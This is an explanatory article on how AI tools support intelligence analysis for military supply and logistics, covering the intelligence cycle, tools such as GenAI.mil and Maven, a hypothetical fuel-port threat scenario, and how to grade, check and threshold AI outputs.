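# AI-assisted intelligence analysis in military sustainment and support, and the ethical risks of relying on it

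## What intelligence analysts do for military supply and support, and where AI enters

In AI-augmented intelligence analysis, an AI system does part of the processing or drafting while a human analyst remains responsible for the judgement. Armed forces use it to translate, sort, search and summarise more reports than their analysts could read. The same kinds of tool support sustainment, the work of keeping forces supplied, moving, repaired, healthy and paid, though public debate about military AI mostly concerns weapons and targeting. In sustainment, a wrong report can send a ship into danger or leave a unit without fuel. The ethical questions are how far people making sustainment decisions may rely on analysis partly done by AI, and who is accountable when the result is wrong.

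### What supply staffs ask of intelligence

Sustainment is a support function, meaning military work that does not itself attack an opponent. An older name for much of it is combat service support, which the U.S. Army's 1990s field manual *FM 100-10* defines as including supply, maintenance, transportation, health services and other services that troops need to carry out their missions. The Defense Logistics Agency, which runs much of the American military's supply chain, supports $55 billion to $60 billion of activity a year and handles roughly 13 billion transactions, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, make and deliver, so a force can't always replace a lost shipment.

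Intelligence analysis is largely a support function that turns collected information into judgements to help someone decide. In supply units, it was a fairly narrow job for a long time. Miller (2019), in *Multi-Domain Intelligence Support for Sustainment*, looked back on eighteen years of counterinsurgency in which these units' intelligence sections had concentrated on protecting convoys, mainly by working out which roads were safe each day. Miller thought the threats were changing, and a close version of the article in Small Wars Journal urged supply headquarters to learn to spot dangers that might start well outside the combat zone.

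*AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics* (Aguirre, 2026) describes some of those dangers: missile strikes on ports, airfields and depots, malware in supply databases, and false GPS signals that send convoys the wrong way. Analysts now have more questions to answer, such as which port is under threat and on which dates, whether someone has compromised a supplier or its software, and what a ship is carrying and who owns it.

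The staffs who field these questions can be small. Army Sustainment Command's intelligence and security office had about 30 military and civilian staff when the U.S. Army's *ASC uses intelligence, security to complete its mission* described it, and they watched for threats to logistics worldwide. Their daily, weekly and monthly products covered bad weather, disease, terrorism, cyberattacks and hostile states, according to the U.S. Army's *Officer uses intelligence information to ensure ASC can conduct its missions*. There is a good, simple argument for giving them machine help, because thirty people cannot read everything relevant to those threats.

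### The intelligence cycle

Agencies usually describe their work as a cycle, but they name the steps differently. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023), a review of the ethical literature, condenses the official versions into six steps. A question about a supply road would go through them roughly as follows.

1. Direction: a commander sets the priority, for instance whether trucks can use a certain road next week.
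2. Collection: the intelligence section plans where an answer might come from and gathers the material. It may have to borrow. During the withdrawal from Iraq the 1st Theater Sustainment Command owned no surveillance assets at all, according to the U.S. Army's *Intelligence Support to Sustainment Operations*. It relied on the units that controlled the ground and on national agencies. What it could offer in return was its convoy drivers, who drove the routes daily and noticed when something had changed.
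3. Processing: staff extract usable information from the raw material, by translating, transcribing, labelling and tidying it.
4. Analysis: analysts judge which of that information bears on the commander's question and combine it with what they already hold.
5. Dissemination: the finished product goes to the people who need it, with a label for its priority. Supply commands in Afghanistan passed their drivers' observations around in a daily graphic summary, as DVIDS's *Intelligence Support to Sustainment Operations in Afghanistan* relates.
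6. Feedback: the commander tells the section what helped and what was missing, which changes the next round of direction.

This cycle turns data into information, and information into intelligence. Blanchard and Taddeo use "data" for unprocessed material, "information" for data that has been extracted, checked and combined into a meaningful form, and "intelligence" for information refined to support a decision. For example, a ship's position signals are data. The fact that this ship has waited outside a harbour for two days, when ships of its type normally wait six hours, is information. The judgement that it is probably surveying the channel, and that a fuel delivery should wait, is intelligence.

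Blanchard and Taddeo point out in a footnote that information fed into an AI system becomes data again, to be processed further. If one tool translates a report, a second summarises the translation and a third ranks the summaries, each later tool works from the previous one's output, including its mistakes. AI is mostly used in processing, analysis and dissemination, and an error made in processing can reach the commander looking like an established fact.

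### Machine learning and language models

An ordinary computer program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, an algorithm instead adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs fit the examples it has received. *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), a study that Britain's signals-intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned from the Royal United Services Institute, explains the main types. In supervised learning, the examples come with answers, such as thousands of harbour photographs labelled with the kind of ship they show. The trained system is then tested on photographs it has never processed before. In unsupervised learning, the photographs have no labels, and the algorithm groups similar ones together. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial, with positive and negative feedback after each attempt.

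Developers use machine learning to train a language model on an enormous quantity of text. The model predicts each fragment of a word from the fragments before it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's numbers when the prediction is wrong. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions. When a staff officer types a request and attaches three reports, the model continues from all of that text, producing its reply one fragment at a time.

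This explains why a single model can translate a port notice, pull out the dates and draft a paragraph about it, where older software needed a separate program for each job. It also explains the best-known weakness, fabrication, which many people call hallucination. A fabrication is a statement in an AI output that its sources do not support. The basic procedure does not compare each finished sentence with the attached reports, and a fabricated statement reads as smoothly as the rest.

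Developers often add a search step that fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The Pentagon advertised this feature when it adopted Google's Gemini models, which draw on stored Google search results. Some service members objected that ordinary web results could contaminate the answers, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Fetched documents can make a model's answers more accurate if the documents are reliable.

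### Three uses of AI in analysis

Babuta and colleagues sorted the ways AI can help an intelligence analyst into three groups, and Blanchard and Taddeo took the scheme over.

Cognitive automation means using machines to do work that people do by looking, listening and using language, such as transcribing speech, translating, matching faces, recognising objects, and summarising text or video. In military supply, the work is often routine. For example, when a port authority posts closures and dredging notices in a language that nobody at headquarters reads, a system translates them into English and puts the dates at the top.

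Filtering, flagging and triage determine what an analyst looks at. Triage here means ranking or filtering incoming material so that analysts see some items first and never see others. A supply headquarters might have a system search several thousand shipping messages and put the forty that concern its fuel pier first. Blanchard and Taddeo describe a University of Missouri team that trained a model to find surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images of about 35,000 square miles of southeastern China. The model matched human analysts' 90% accuracy and worked eighty times faster. Blanchard and Taddeo also quote an American intelligence chief's estimate that examining twenty years of future imagery by hand would take eight million analysts.

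The "never" in that definition is literal. Babuta and colleagues cite the British oversight commissioner, who was confident that analysts do not review most of the data that the agencies gather in bulk. This is reassuring for privacy, as the commissioner intended, but it also means that a badly tuned filter can hide an important message from analysts, and nobody will know to look for it.

Behavioural analytics looks for patterns in data about individuals to draw conclusions about them or forecast what they will do. If a contractor at a fuel depot began downloading delivery schedules at night, a system that had learned the depot's normal pattern would flag the change. This use has the weakest support of the three. Babuta and colleagues expected systems that try to predict individual behaviour to be of limited value in assessing threats, and Blanchard and Taddeo found commentators generally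 pessimistic about predicting events below the level of whole populations. The night-time downloads would be a reason to ask the contractor about them, but very weak evidence of sabotage.

The scheme is dated. Babuta and colleagues used GPT-2 as their example of an impressive language model, but a current model can translate, rank and summarise a message in one step, so the first two groups now overlap. The scheme also puts logistics under a separate heading, the automation of office processes, alongside human resources and accounting. That made sense for an intelligence agency's own stores, but it fits a supply command less well, because a forecast of spare-part demand and a judgement about an enemy may appear there on the same screen.

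The distinction still matters because supply forecasts are easier to check than threat judgments. If a system forecasts that a battalion will need 200 truck tyres and it needs 90, somebody finds out within months. But when a ship avoids a port because an analyst judged that an attack was imminent, nobody may ever learn whether the attack was coming. A good record of forecasting stock is therefore little guide to how far a commander should trust the same software on threats.

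All three uses leave a person to accept or reject the machine's output, but automation bias and opacity make that harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned service members against defaulting to a machine's judgement in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Opacity means that a user or overseer cannot find out why a system produced a given output. Babuta and colleagues report widespread concern that such "black box" methods could leave nobody properly accountable for the decision.

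### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

The most widely used American tool is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 and had a million users within two months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By September 2026, it had drawn more than 2 million users in one week, according to the Pentagon's top AI officer, cited in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The site offered Google's Gemini first. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Military Times, 2026) reported that a version of ChatGPT for military users and a government edition of Grok arrived at the end of August 2026. It also reported that the site is for unclassified work, including sensitive material that still needs protection, and that its purposes include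 planning, logistics and administration. An official of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggested using the technology to reconcile supply records with maintenance records and draft transport requirements.

In its favourite example, the Pentagon told Congress that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. That comparison shows how quickly the order was written but not how good it was. The same is true of the figures for a tool that a Pentagon team built for officials guarding the football World Cup. The tool cut the time needed to write a spot report, a short account of something just observed, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

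Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is closer to intelligence work proper. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a program for labelling drone imagery. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, describes software that analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and picks out possible threats and targets. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. The head of the Army's Maven training plan said in a U.S. Army article in spring 2026 that use of the system was spreading so fast that training had to follow as quickly as possible.

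Maven was first used for targeting, but Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, now counts logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgeting among its uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Harper quotes Stanley celebrating 13,000 targets struck in 38 days and then asking whether American supply chains could support fighting at that rate for months or years. Stanley said the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not good at connecting its supply data all the way back to the manufacturer.

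The Army has a further set of tools that belong to logistics more than to intelligence:

- Weapon System 360 is a dashboard of the Army's supply chain that can trace a bottleneck down to the individual part and supplier, according to the U.S. Army's *The Data Advantage*.
- ParaLine, a scanning app, cut one medical company's inventory from weeks to a few days, and CheckMate, still in development in March 2026, will guide soldiers through vehicle inspections with AI help. Both appear in Grant (2026), in *Army previews apps that put supply chain power into Soldier’s hands*.
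- A maintenance chatbot helps soldiers diagnose faults. The Army had deployed it throughout the service by February 2026, according to DVIDS's *Army Senior Sustainer urges speed, innovation*.
- A $48.1 million Palantir system for tracking ammunition will replace nine older ones. Palantir has a year to build it, as Military Times' *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (2026) reported in September.

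Nonetheless, logistics and intelligence data increasingly appear on the same screens. The Army's new command software shows supply data alongside intelligence in a shared picture, according to the U.S. Army's *Building a Data-Centric Sustainment Enterprise*. The Marines have been testing what they call a "logistics decision engine" for the Pacific, as Hlad reported in *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026). China's armed forces use a network of sensors to monitor fuel stocks and distribution in real time, and they have tested AI platforms that predict what units will need, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *China’s Military AI Logistics*.

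Most of this information comes from officials and contractors who want the tools to succeed, and much else is secret. The Pentagon is developing AI for its classified networks separately from GenAI.mil, and outsiders mostly cannot find out which reports an intelligence section gives to which model, or how often the output is wrong. The public record therefore includes many user counts but few error rates. Secrecy also limits researchers. Blanchard and Taddeo had to rely on public information, much of it American. Babuta and colleagues held confidential interviews with people inside the British agencies, and in exchange they omitted or sanitised some of what they learned.

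AI also makes it harder to know what needs to be secret. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, offered a hypothetical case that MeriTalk reported. A user gives an AI system maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected, and asks which units will struggle in the next 60 days. The system's answer lists military weaknesses that no single document contained.

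### A fuel port under possible threat

General Randall Reed, who heads U.S. Transportation Command, said in a September 2026 speech that AI could randomise routes and predict trouble, making supply lines harder for an enemy to anticipate. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate the algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" (DefenseScoop, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, 2026).

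In a hypothetical example of such a decision, a supply headquarters has a tanker at sea with fuel for three brigades, which have enough left for ten days. The fuel would reach them in five days through the nearest port, or in nine through a second port farther down the coast. The second route ends with a long road on which trucks have come under fire. The commander has 24 hours to choose, after which the ship can no longer change course in time.

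The headquarters has four intelligence analysts and about 600 items from the past month: harbour notices and local news in a language that only one of them reads, ship-tracking data, drivers' debriefs, and reports from allies. An AI system translates the items, ranks them and drafts a half-page summary for the commander. Intelligence work of this kind is fairly ordinary. In 2014, fifteen intelligence soldiers from a real supply command in Hawaii went to the Coast Guard to learn how to assess threats to Honolulu Harbor (Garver, *Army, Coast Guard intel troops share experiences to increase harbor awareness*, 2014).

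Four things in the invented pile matter most. A dock worker has posted online that divers were at the fuel pier two nights in a row. A port notice published three weeks earlier announces an underwater inspection of the pier this month. An allied report states that an armed group "may be considering" an attack on "the port", without naming the port. Three later reports repeat the allied report without citing it, so one uncertain claim appears to come from four sources.

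If the tanker goes in and the threat is real, its crew, the dock workers and the families who live beside the storage tanks are in danger. Turning the tanker away puts truck drivers on the dangerous road and brings the brigades within a day of running out of fuel, all needlessly if the threat is not real.

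## Deciding which analysis tasks to give to AI

The headquarters with the tanker at sea could give an AI system all 600 items, some of them or none. Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence* that each of these choices needs a justification. Armed forces that use AI too much or for the wrong things take on risks, and those that use it too little lose any benefit it would have brought. The paper also argues that the decision should be reversible, so that a commander can drop the tool or start using it if the first choice turns out badly. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory.

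### The case for using AI

Suppose 400 of the 600 items are in a language that only one of the four analysts reads, and each takes that analyst five minutes. Reading them all would take more than 33 hours, but the commander has only 24. Without machine translation, some items will go unread. One of them could be the port notice about the underwater inspection, which may explain the divers at the fuel pier. If nobody at the headquarters reads the notice it already has, a tanker might turn away and trucks might take the dangerous road.

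The main argument for using AI is that analysts have too much data to process, a problem national agencies face on a far larger scale. *The ethics of artificial intelligence in defence* (Taddeo, 2024) presents AI-augmented analysis as a response to volumes of data that "overwhelm all previous forms of analytic tradecraft". Modern Diplomacy quotes this line in its review of the book, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026).

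Other advocates stress what analysts could do with the time AI saves them. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, predicts that analysis will become broader and deeper and reach decision-makers faster. It expects AI to take over routine jobs such as translation first, and later to answer policymakers' questions more directly. *Generative AI and Intelligence Assessment*, an article in the RUSI Journal, makes a more cautious case for AI as a "co-pilot" that frees busy analysts for work that depends on their expertise. It accepts that the tools fabricate information and carry biases.

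Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Ellis promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" but would help them draft key judgements. However, drafting a report's key judgements seems to be part of the thinking.

Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads U.S. Special Operations Command, credits faster AI-enabled analysis with missions that would have been impossible years ago. Bradley also warned that hostile groups with simple AI tools are making leaders doubt what they see online. AI therefore helps analysts read more, but it also adds false material to what they read.

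### The case against

The critics mostly object to armed forces adopting AI before anyone knows how well it does the job in question. Few of them want analysts to go without it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, welcome the Pentagon's removal of old barriers to buying AI. They object that the Pentagon now requires adoption of the newest models within 30 days of release but has not built up the staff and facilities to test them at that pace.

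Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a test on which leading models fabricated answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The test dates from 2025, so those models are old, and answering from memory is harder than working from an attached document. Still, such a wide range is a good reason not to assume that a score for one model or job applies to another.

Algorithms in Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-imagery program, became less accurate when conditions changed. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that algorithms that were good enough in deserts fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the green landscape of the Philippines. In Ukraine they failed to recognise objects in snow, or to tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret. Retraining on new images raised accuracy again, but it took time, which an army may not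 have in the first days of a war. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, calls such a change in conditions a context shift and lists it among the main limits of AI tools for military decisions. CSET adds that no system can remove the uncertainty from questions such as what the enemy will do next.

There is also little evidence that AI improves the decisions people make using intelligence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on public-source intelligence and cyber cases, found no paper that tested whether people with AI-assisted intelligence decided faster or more accurately. One evaluation in the survey had models help with triage, searching and report drafting. The models could produce structured drafts in the first two stages, but none wrote an acceptable report on who was behind a complex attack.

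*Quiet Cognitive Coup of GenAI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, accepts that AI is suited to filtering large datasets and translating, but describes generative AI as a "co-author" of the analyst's reasoning. An analyst who starts from an AI draft has already received a view of what matters.

This evidence strongly supports using AI on material that analysts would otherwise leave unread, but it gives much weaker support for letting AI make judgements for them.

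### The three-purpose scheme

Taddeo and colleagues sort the military uses of AI by what the armed forces want to achieve with them.

- Sustainment and support covers office work, logistics, and the security of the networks and infrastructure that defence depends on.
- Adversarial and non-kinetic uses act against an opponent without physical force. Most are cyber operations, both defensive and offensive.
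- Adversarial and kinetic uses belong to combat, from helping soldiers identify targets to weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

They chose purposes over functions for two reasons. Staff can easily use an AI system for a job its designers never planned, so its design does little to determine whether its use is ethical. And the purposes of armed forces change slowly, so rules tied to them should outlast any particular tool.

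Each category of use keeps the ethical requirements of the previous one and adds more. Support uses must respect transparency and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to contest and override the system's recommendations. Non-kinetic attacks also require meaningful human control and measures against escalation. Kinetic uses must also meet further demands from just war theory, such as distinguishing combatants from civilians, and respect the dignity of the people under attack.

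Using an AI system in an attack carries all the risks of using one in supply, along with new ones such as retaliation. For example, if nobody can find out why a system sends fuel to one base and not another, that is a problem for the supply staff. A cyber unit that uses a similar system to disable an enemy network has the same problem.

Under the rule, an armed force that places a task too high on the scale wastes effort on safeguards. Placing it too low is worse, because the force then omits duties that someone's safety may depend on.

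Taddeo and colleagues' five ethical principles apply to both support and non-kinetic uses, but the test for whether a use is justified differs. For a support tool, they would weigh faster decisions and better distribution of supplies against the loss of jobs, expertise and autonomy. For an offensive cyber tool, they would ask whether its use is necessary, humane and proportionate, and whether it spares people who are not legitimate targets.

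### Does intelligence analysis belong under support?

Taddeo's 2024 book uses AI-augmented intelligence analysis as its case study of sustainment and support. The slides in Taddeo, *Charting New Waters*, also list "AI for intelligence" under support, and they list "AI for tactical decision" under kinetic uses.

For much of what a supply headquarters reads, this seems right, since a summary of dredging schedules is not used to attack anyone. But a report on a ship's cargo can lead to an armed boarding within hours. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that this nearly happened in 2026, after an AI-assisted report misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. The 2021 paper's own section on support uses includes an even more extreme case, in which a defence agency has a few minutes to decide whether a missile launch is a threat and how to respond.

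Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, divide the field differently. They group intelligence processing with target nomination, as decision support, and treat logistics and bureaucratic work separately. This associates a cargo report much more closely with the use of force. Their grouping also has a weakness, because they classify systems and deliberately set aside the context in which people use them. A system that translates port notices would be grouped with target nomination even if a clerk used the translations only to book a berth.

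Classifying a task as "support" does not help decide whether to give it to AI. Defence Connect's *Artificial intelligence in the defence context* describes Gospel and Lavender, Israeli systems that nominate targets for human approval, as "targeting support systems" and not weapons. By that definition, nearly every task short of firing a weapon would count as support. AI Now Institute's *AI admin tools pose a threat to national security* warns that giving AI even routine jobs, such as resolving IT tickets, can bring risks into defence systems.

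Taddeo and colleagues have a good reply to the cargo objection, because in their scheme the duties depend on the purpose of a use, whatever the tool. If harbour staff use an AI-assisted cargo report to decide which crane to reserve, that is support, but if a commander uses the same report to decide whether to board the ship, the purpose is adversarial and probably kinetic, and the heavier duties apply. On this view, the scheme doesn't understate the stakes, and anyone who still treats the report as support has misapplied the scheme.

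The reply is correct, but several of the duties, such as testing the tool for the job and keeping a trail back to the sources, apply when the analyst makes the report. If the purpose changes afterward, nobody can go back and make the report with more care. The stated purpose can also be incomplete from the start. Maven began as an intelligence effort, and for several years even its internal discussions did not mention targeting, but Manson found that some of its founders had always had targeting in mind.

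A change of purpose should therefore count as a new decision to use AI. Because the earlier approval covered only cranes, the commander who wants to board the ship has to justify relying on the report for that purpose, and somebody has to go back to the original cargo documents first.

The commander can do this only if the report includes a note of its purpose and which parts a machine produced. The Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon on AI ethics in 2020, suggested that some systems keep records of who used them and for what purpose, partly to limit "off-label use". Leonel Garciga, an Army technology official, told DefenseScoop that the Army's technical controls usually catch people who try intelligence work on a platform that isn't ready for it. These controls work on the platform, but a finished report can be emailed to people who have never used it.

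Analysts can also often foresee the change. Anyone identifying the cargo of a foreign ship in a war zone knows that the answer might lead to a boarding, and should work to the stricter standard from the start. So "support" is a reasonable default label for intelligence analysis in a supply headquarters, but the wrong one for reports on threats and suspicious cargoes.

### Grading tasks

CSET advises commanders to set when, where and in what context their staff may use AI decision tools, with criteria that depend on risk. Four questions cover most of what a supply headquarters needs to ask about a task: how bad the result would be if the output were wrong, whether anyone could undo it, how easily a person can check the output, and whether there is time to check before somebody acts.

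| Task | Result of an error | Can staff undo it? | Ease of checking | Time | What to give to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting job descriptions | A soldier's file lists the wrong duties | Yes, by correcting the file | Easy, since the soldier can read it | Weeks | All the drafting, with checks on a sample |
| Translating a port closure notice to book a berth | A ship arrives while the port is shut | Mostly, at the price of a delay | Easy for anyone who reads the language | Days | The translation, with a person confirming dates and places |
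| Ranking the 600 items on the fuel port | Analysts miss the notice that explains the divers | Only until the tanker can no longer turn | Hard, because the error sits among items that nobody opens | Under 24 hours | A first ranking, while analysts also search for themselves |
| Judging whether the fuel pier will come under attack | Deaths at the port or on the road | No | Very hard, even afterwards | Under 24 hours | Finding and laying out the evidence, but not the judgement |

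Staff should not average the answers into a single score. If nobody checked an output, the fact that it was quick to check does not make a fatal error any more acceptable. A sensible rule is that when an error would be serious and permanent, staff should rely on the AI output only if they can check it in the time they have. Otherwise, they should give the system a smaller part of the job.

A task's risk grade depends on the circumstances as well as the task, so it can change overnight. Translating the port notice is low-risk when a clerk needs it to book a berth. Once the commander is using it to decide whether the divers were inspectors or saboteurs, a mistake in the inspection date could send the tanker into an attack, so the one analyst who reads the language should read the notice line by line.

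When time is short, AI is more attractive and people are less likely to check its output. In the missile example, an agency with a few minutes to decide gains most from a system that combines satellite and sensor data at once, but it has almost no chance to verify the result. Any confidence in that result has to come from tests done long before the launch.

In choosing tasks for AI, staff are most likely to misjudge how easy the output is to check, because a report that looks complete seems easy to approve. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared professional situation reports on natural disasters with reports that AI models had written from social media posts. On one cyclone, an AI judge scored the best group of machine reports at 0.827 out of 1 for covering the expected topics and the human reports at 0.821, which is effectively a tie. A second judge scored the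 human reports slightly higher. But across three storms, the machine reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day.

The main cause was that most of the official figures had never been in the posts, rather than fabrication. Between 85% and 90% of the numbers in the machine reports did appear in the posts, and 24 of the 25 matches that Kumar examined by hand were sound. Somebody who checked such a report number by number would have approved nearly all of it without learning how much was missing.

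### How much time is left after checking

A report might take an analyst 60 minutes to write by hand and an AI system 5 minutes to draft. If the draft makes 12 factual claims and the analyst needs 3 minutes to check each one against its source, checking takes 36 minutes and the whole job takes 41, so using AI saves 19 minutes. A claimed saving of 55 minutes leaves out the 36 minutes of checking.

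Small changes can eliminate the time saved. If the sources are long and each check takes 5 minutes, the job takes 65 minutes, and the analyst would have finished sooner without AI. The checks also cover only what is in the draft. Searching the sources for omissions, which were the problem in Kumar's machine reports, would add 15 minutes and bring the original 41 minutes to 56.

In eight hours, one analyst could write 8 reports by hand, finish 11 with AI and full checks, or produce 96 unchecked AI drafts. A commander who expects anything near 96 is in effect ordering the analyst to stop checking.

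An analyst can save more time without skipping any checks by spending less time on claims that could not change the decision. If only 4 of the 12 claims could change it, the analyst might spend 3 minutes on each of those and 1 minute on each of the rest. The job then takes 25 minutes. The analyst may miss errors in the minor claims, and the approach depends on knowing which claims are minor.

In the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*, an operations officer praised the time that AI saves on meeting summaries but noted that final products still need human refinement. The largest saving claimed in the Army's accounts was on a more routine task. *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* reports that the service used a language model to update 300,000 personnel descriptions in a week, which would have taken people 50,000 hours at 10 minutes each.

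Staff could check the model's work properly and still keep most of that saving. Reviewing 1,000 randomly chosen descriptions, at 10 minutes each, would take about 167 hours and show roughly how often the model went wrong. Staff could then correct the remaining errors as soldiers noticed them. A sample works for personnel files because each error is small and can be fixed later. It would not be enough for the half-page summary on the tanker, where one wrong sentence could determine which way the ship turns.

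## Sorting incoming material and extracting facts from it

Before anyone can summarise the 600 items for the commander, software has to put them into a form that four analysts can search and compare. It does this in a series of steps called a pipeline. Mistakes carry over from one step to the next, and small losses add up. If each of five steps keeps 95% of the important facts, and the losses are independent, about 77% of those facts remain at the end (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

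### The steps of a pipeline

Transcription and translation usually come first. A speech model turns recordings of the drivers' debriefs into text, and a translation model puts the harbour notices into English. Blanchard and Taddeo mention that analysts can then search a transcript by keyword. This saves a lot of listening, but a search will miss any name the model misheard. If "Pier 15" has become "Pier 50", an analyst who searches for Pier 15 finds nothing and has no reason to suspect a mistake. The driver would spot the error at once, but few headquarters send transcripts back to drivers. Only the one analyst who reads the language of the notices could catch a mistranslation, and only by opening the original.

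The next step, extraction, pulls names, places, dates and cargoes out of the text and puts them into a table. Hedges tend to disappear in this step. The allied report that a group "may be considering" an attack on "the port" could become a row with "attack" in one column and the name of the nearest port in another. That row would omit the report's uncertainty and name a port the report didn't name. Someone who receives only the table can't see these changes, so each row should keep a link to the sentence it came from.

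Matching means identifying records about the same thing. The software compares fields such as a ship's name, registration number and last port. It adds points for each agreement, with more for a rare name than for a common one, and treats two records as one ship if the total is high enough. If it wrongly merges two ships that share a name, it adds one ship's history to the other's. Nobody learns that a ship has visited the port twice if the software files it under two spellings. In the fuel-port example, the software would also have to identify three later reports as repeats of the allied one, even if their wording differs. An analyst who knows how these agencies borrow from each other has the best chance of noticing the repetition.

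An anomaly score measures how far something is from normal. If ships of a certain type wait 6 hours outside the harbour on average, with a standard deviation of 3 hours, a ship that has waited 48 hours is 14 standard deviations above the average, but the score doesn't show why it waited. *The Predictive Turn* (Grajales, 2025) describes an Army exercise in which supply staff tracked fuel use for five days and found sharp jumps on two of them. People who knew that commanders had reorganised the force, adding armoured units and removing light infantry, could explain the jumps. Software with only the fuel figures would have flagged them as unusual. A saboteur who keeps normal hours and files normal paperwork gets a low score, so probably nobody will notice until after the sabotage.

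In the last step, ranking, the software combines its scores and puts, say, forty items in front of the analysts. Nobody will notice what it has hidden unless somebody reads a random sample of the rest. If analysts read 50 of the 560 low-ranked items and find two that matter, the 560 probably include about 22 important items. That estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it is a clear sign that the ranking has failed. Reading the sample takes about four hours at five minutes an item.

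### Precision, recall and the threshold

Recall and precision measure how well a system finds relevant items. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the system finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Most models give each item a score, and the system flags items whose score reaches a set threshold.

Suppose a supply command receives 10,000 shipments, and somebody has compromised 50 of them by tampering with them or swapping in counterfeit parts. A model catches 90% of the compromised shipments and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

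- Correct flags: 90% of 50 = 45
- False alarms: 5% of 9,950 ≈ 498
- Total flags: about 543
- Precision: 45 ÷ 543 ≈ 8%
- Compromised shipments missed: 5

The model catches 90% of compromised shipments, but 11 out of 12 of its flags are wrong. Clean shipments outnumber compromised ones by 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on the clean ones produces more false flags than correct ones. An officer who hears only the 90% figure might expect most flags to be right. The flags are still useful, since a flagged shipment is about 17 times as likely to be compromised as one picked at random.

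Overall accuracy, the share of all shipments that the model classifies correctly, is a poor guide to the model's usefulness. This model's accuracy is about 95%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.5% while missing every shipment it should have flagged.

Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If a vendor tested the same model on 1,000 compromised and 1,000 clean shipments, it would raise 900 correct flags and 50 false ones. The vendor could then truthfully advertise a precision of about 95%. Before buying, a supply command should ask what proportion of the test shipments were compromised, then recalculate the precision using the proportion in its own shipments.

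Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The rates for the strict and loose settings below are invented, like those for the original, but the pattern is typical. The last column is based on an assumed half hour for a person to check each flag.

| Threshold | Compromised shipments caught | Clean shipments flagged | Total flags | Precision | Missed | Hours of checking |
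|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 50 | 80 | 38% | 20 | 40 |
| Original | 45 | 498 | 543 | 8% | 5 | 271 |
| Loose | 49 | 1,990 | 2,039 | 2% | 1 | 1,020 |

Moving from the strict setting to the original one catches 15 more bad shipments but requires 463 more checks, or about 31 per additional bad shipment caught. Moving from the original setting to the loose one catches 4 more but requires 1,496 more checks, or 374 per additional bad shipment. That second step might be worth it if a compromised shipment could contain a bomb, but surely not if the worst case is a crate with too few blankets. Because the choice depends on how serious an error would be, the commander should make it and write it down. Often the setting is a default chosen by an engineer who didn't know what was in the crates.

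The staff also need enough time to check the flags. Four analysts working eight hours a day would need more than eight days to check all 543. If they have only two days, they will either skip most of the flags or glance at each one, and actual recall will fall below 90%.

### The search for missile sites

A satellite-image study that Blanchard and Taddeo cite, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017), illustrates these numbers in practice. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on images of 94 known sites in China, all outside the region they meant to search. They shifted, flipped and rotated these images to make about 890,000 training examples. They then divided images of some 88,600 square kilometres of southeastern China into 19.7 million overlapping squares and ran the network on each one.

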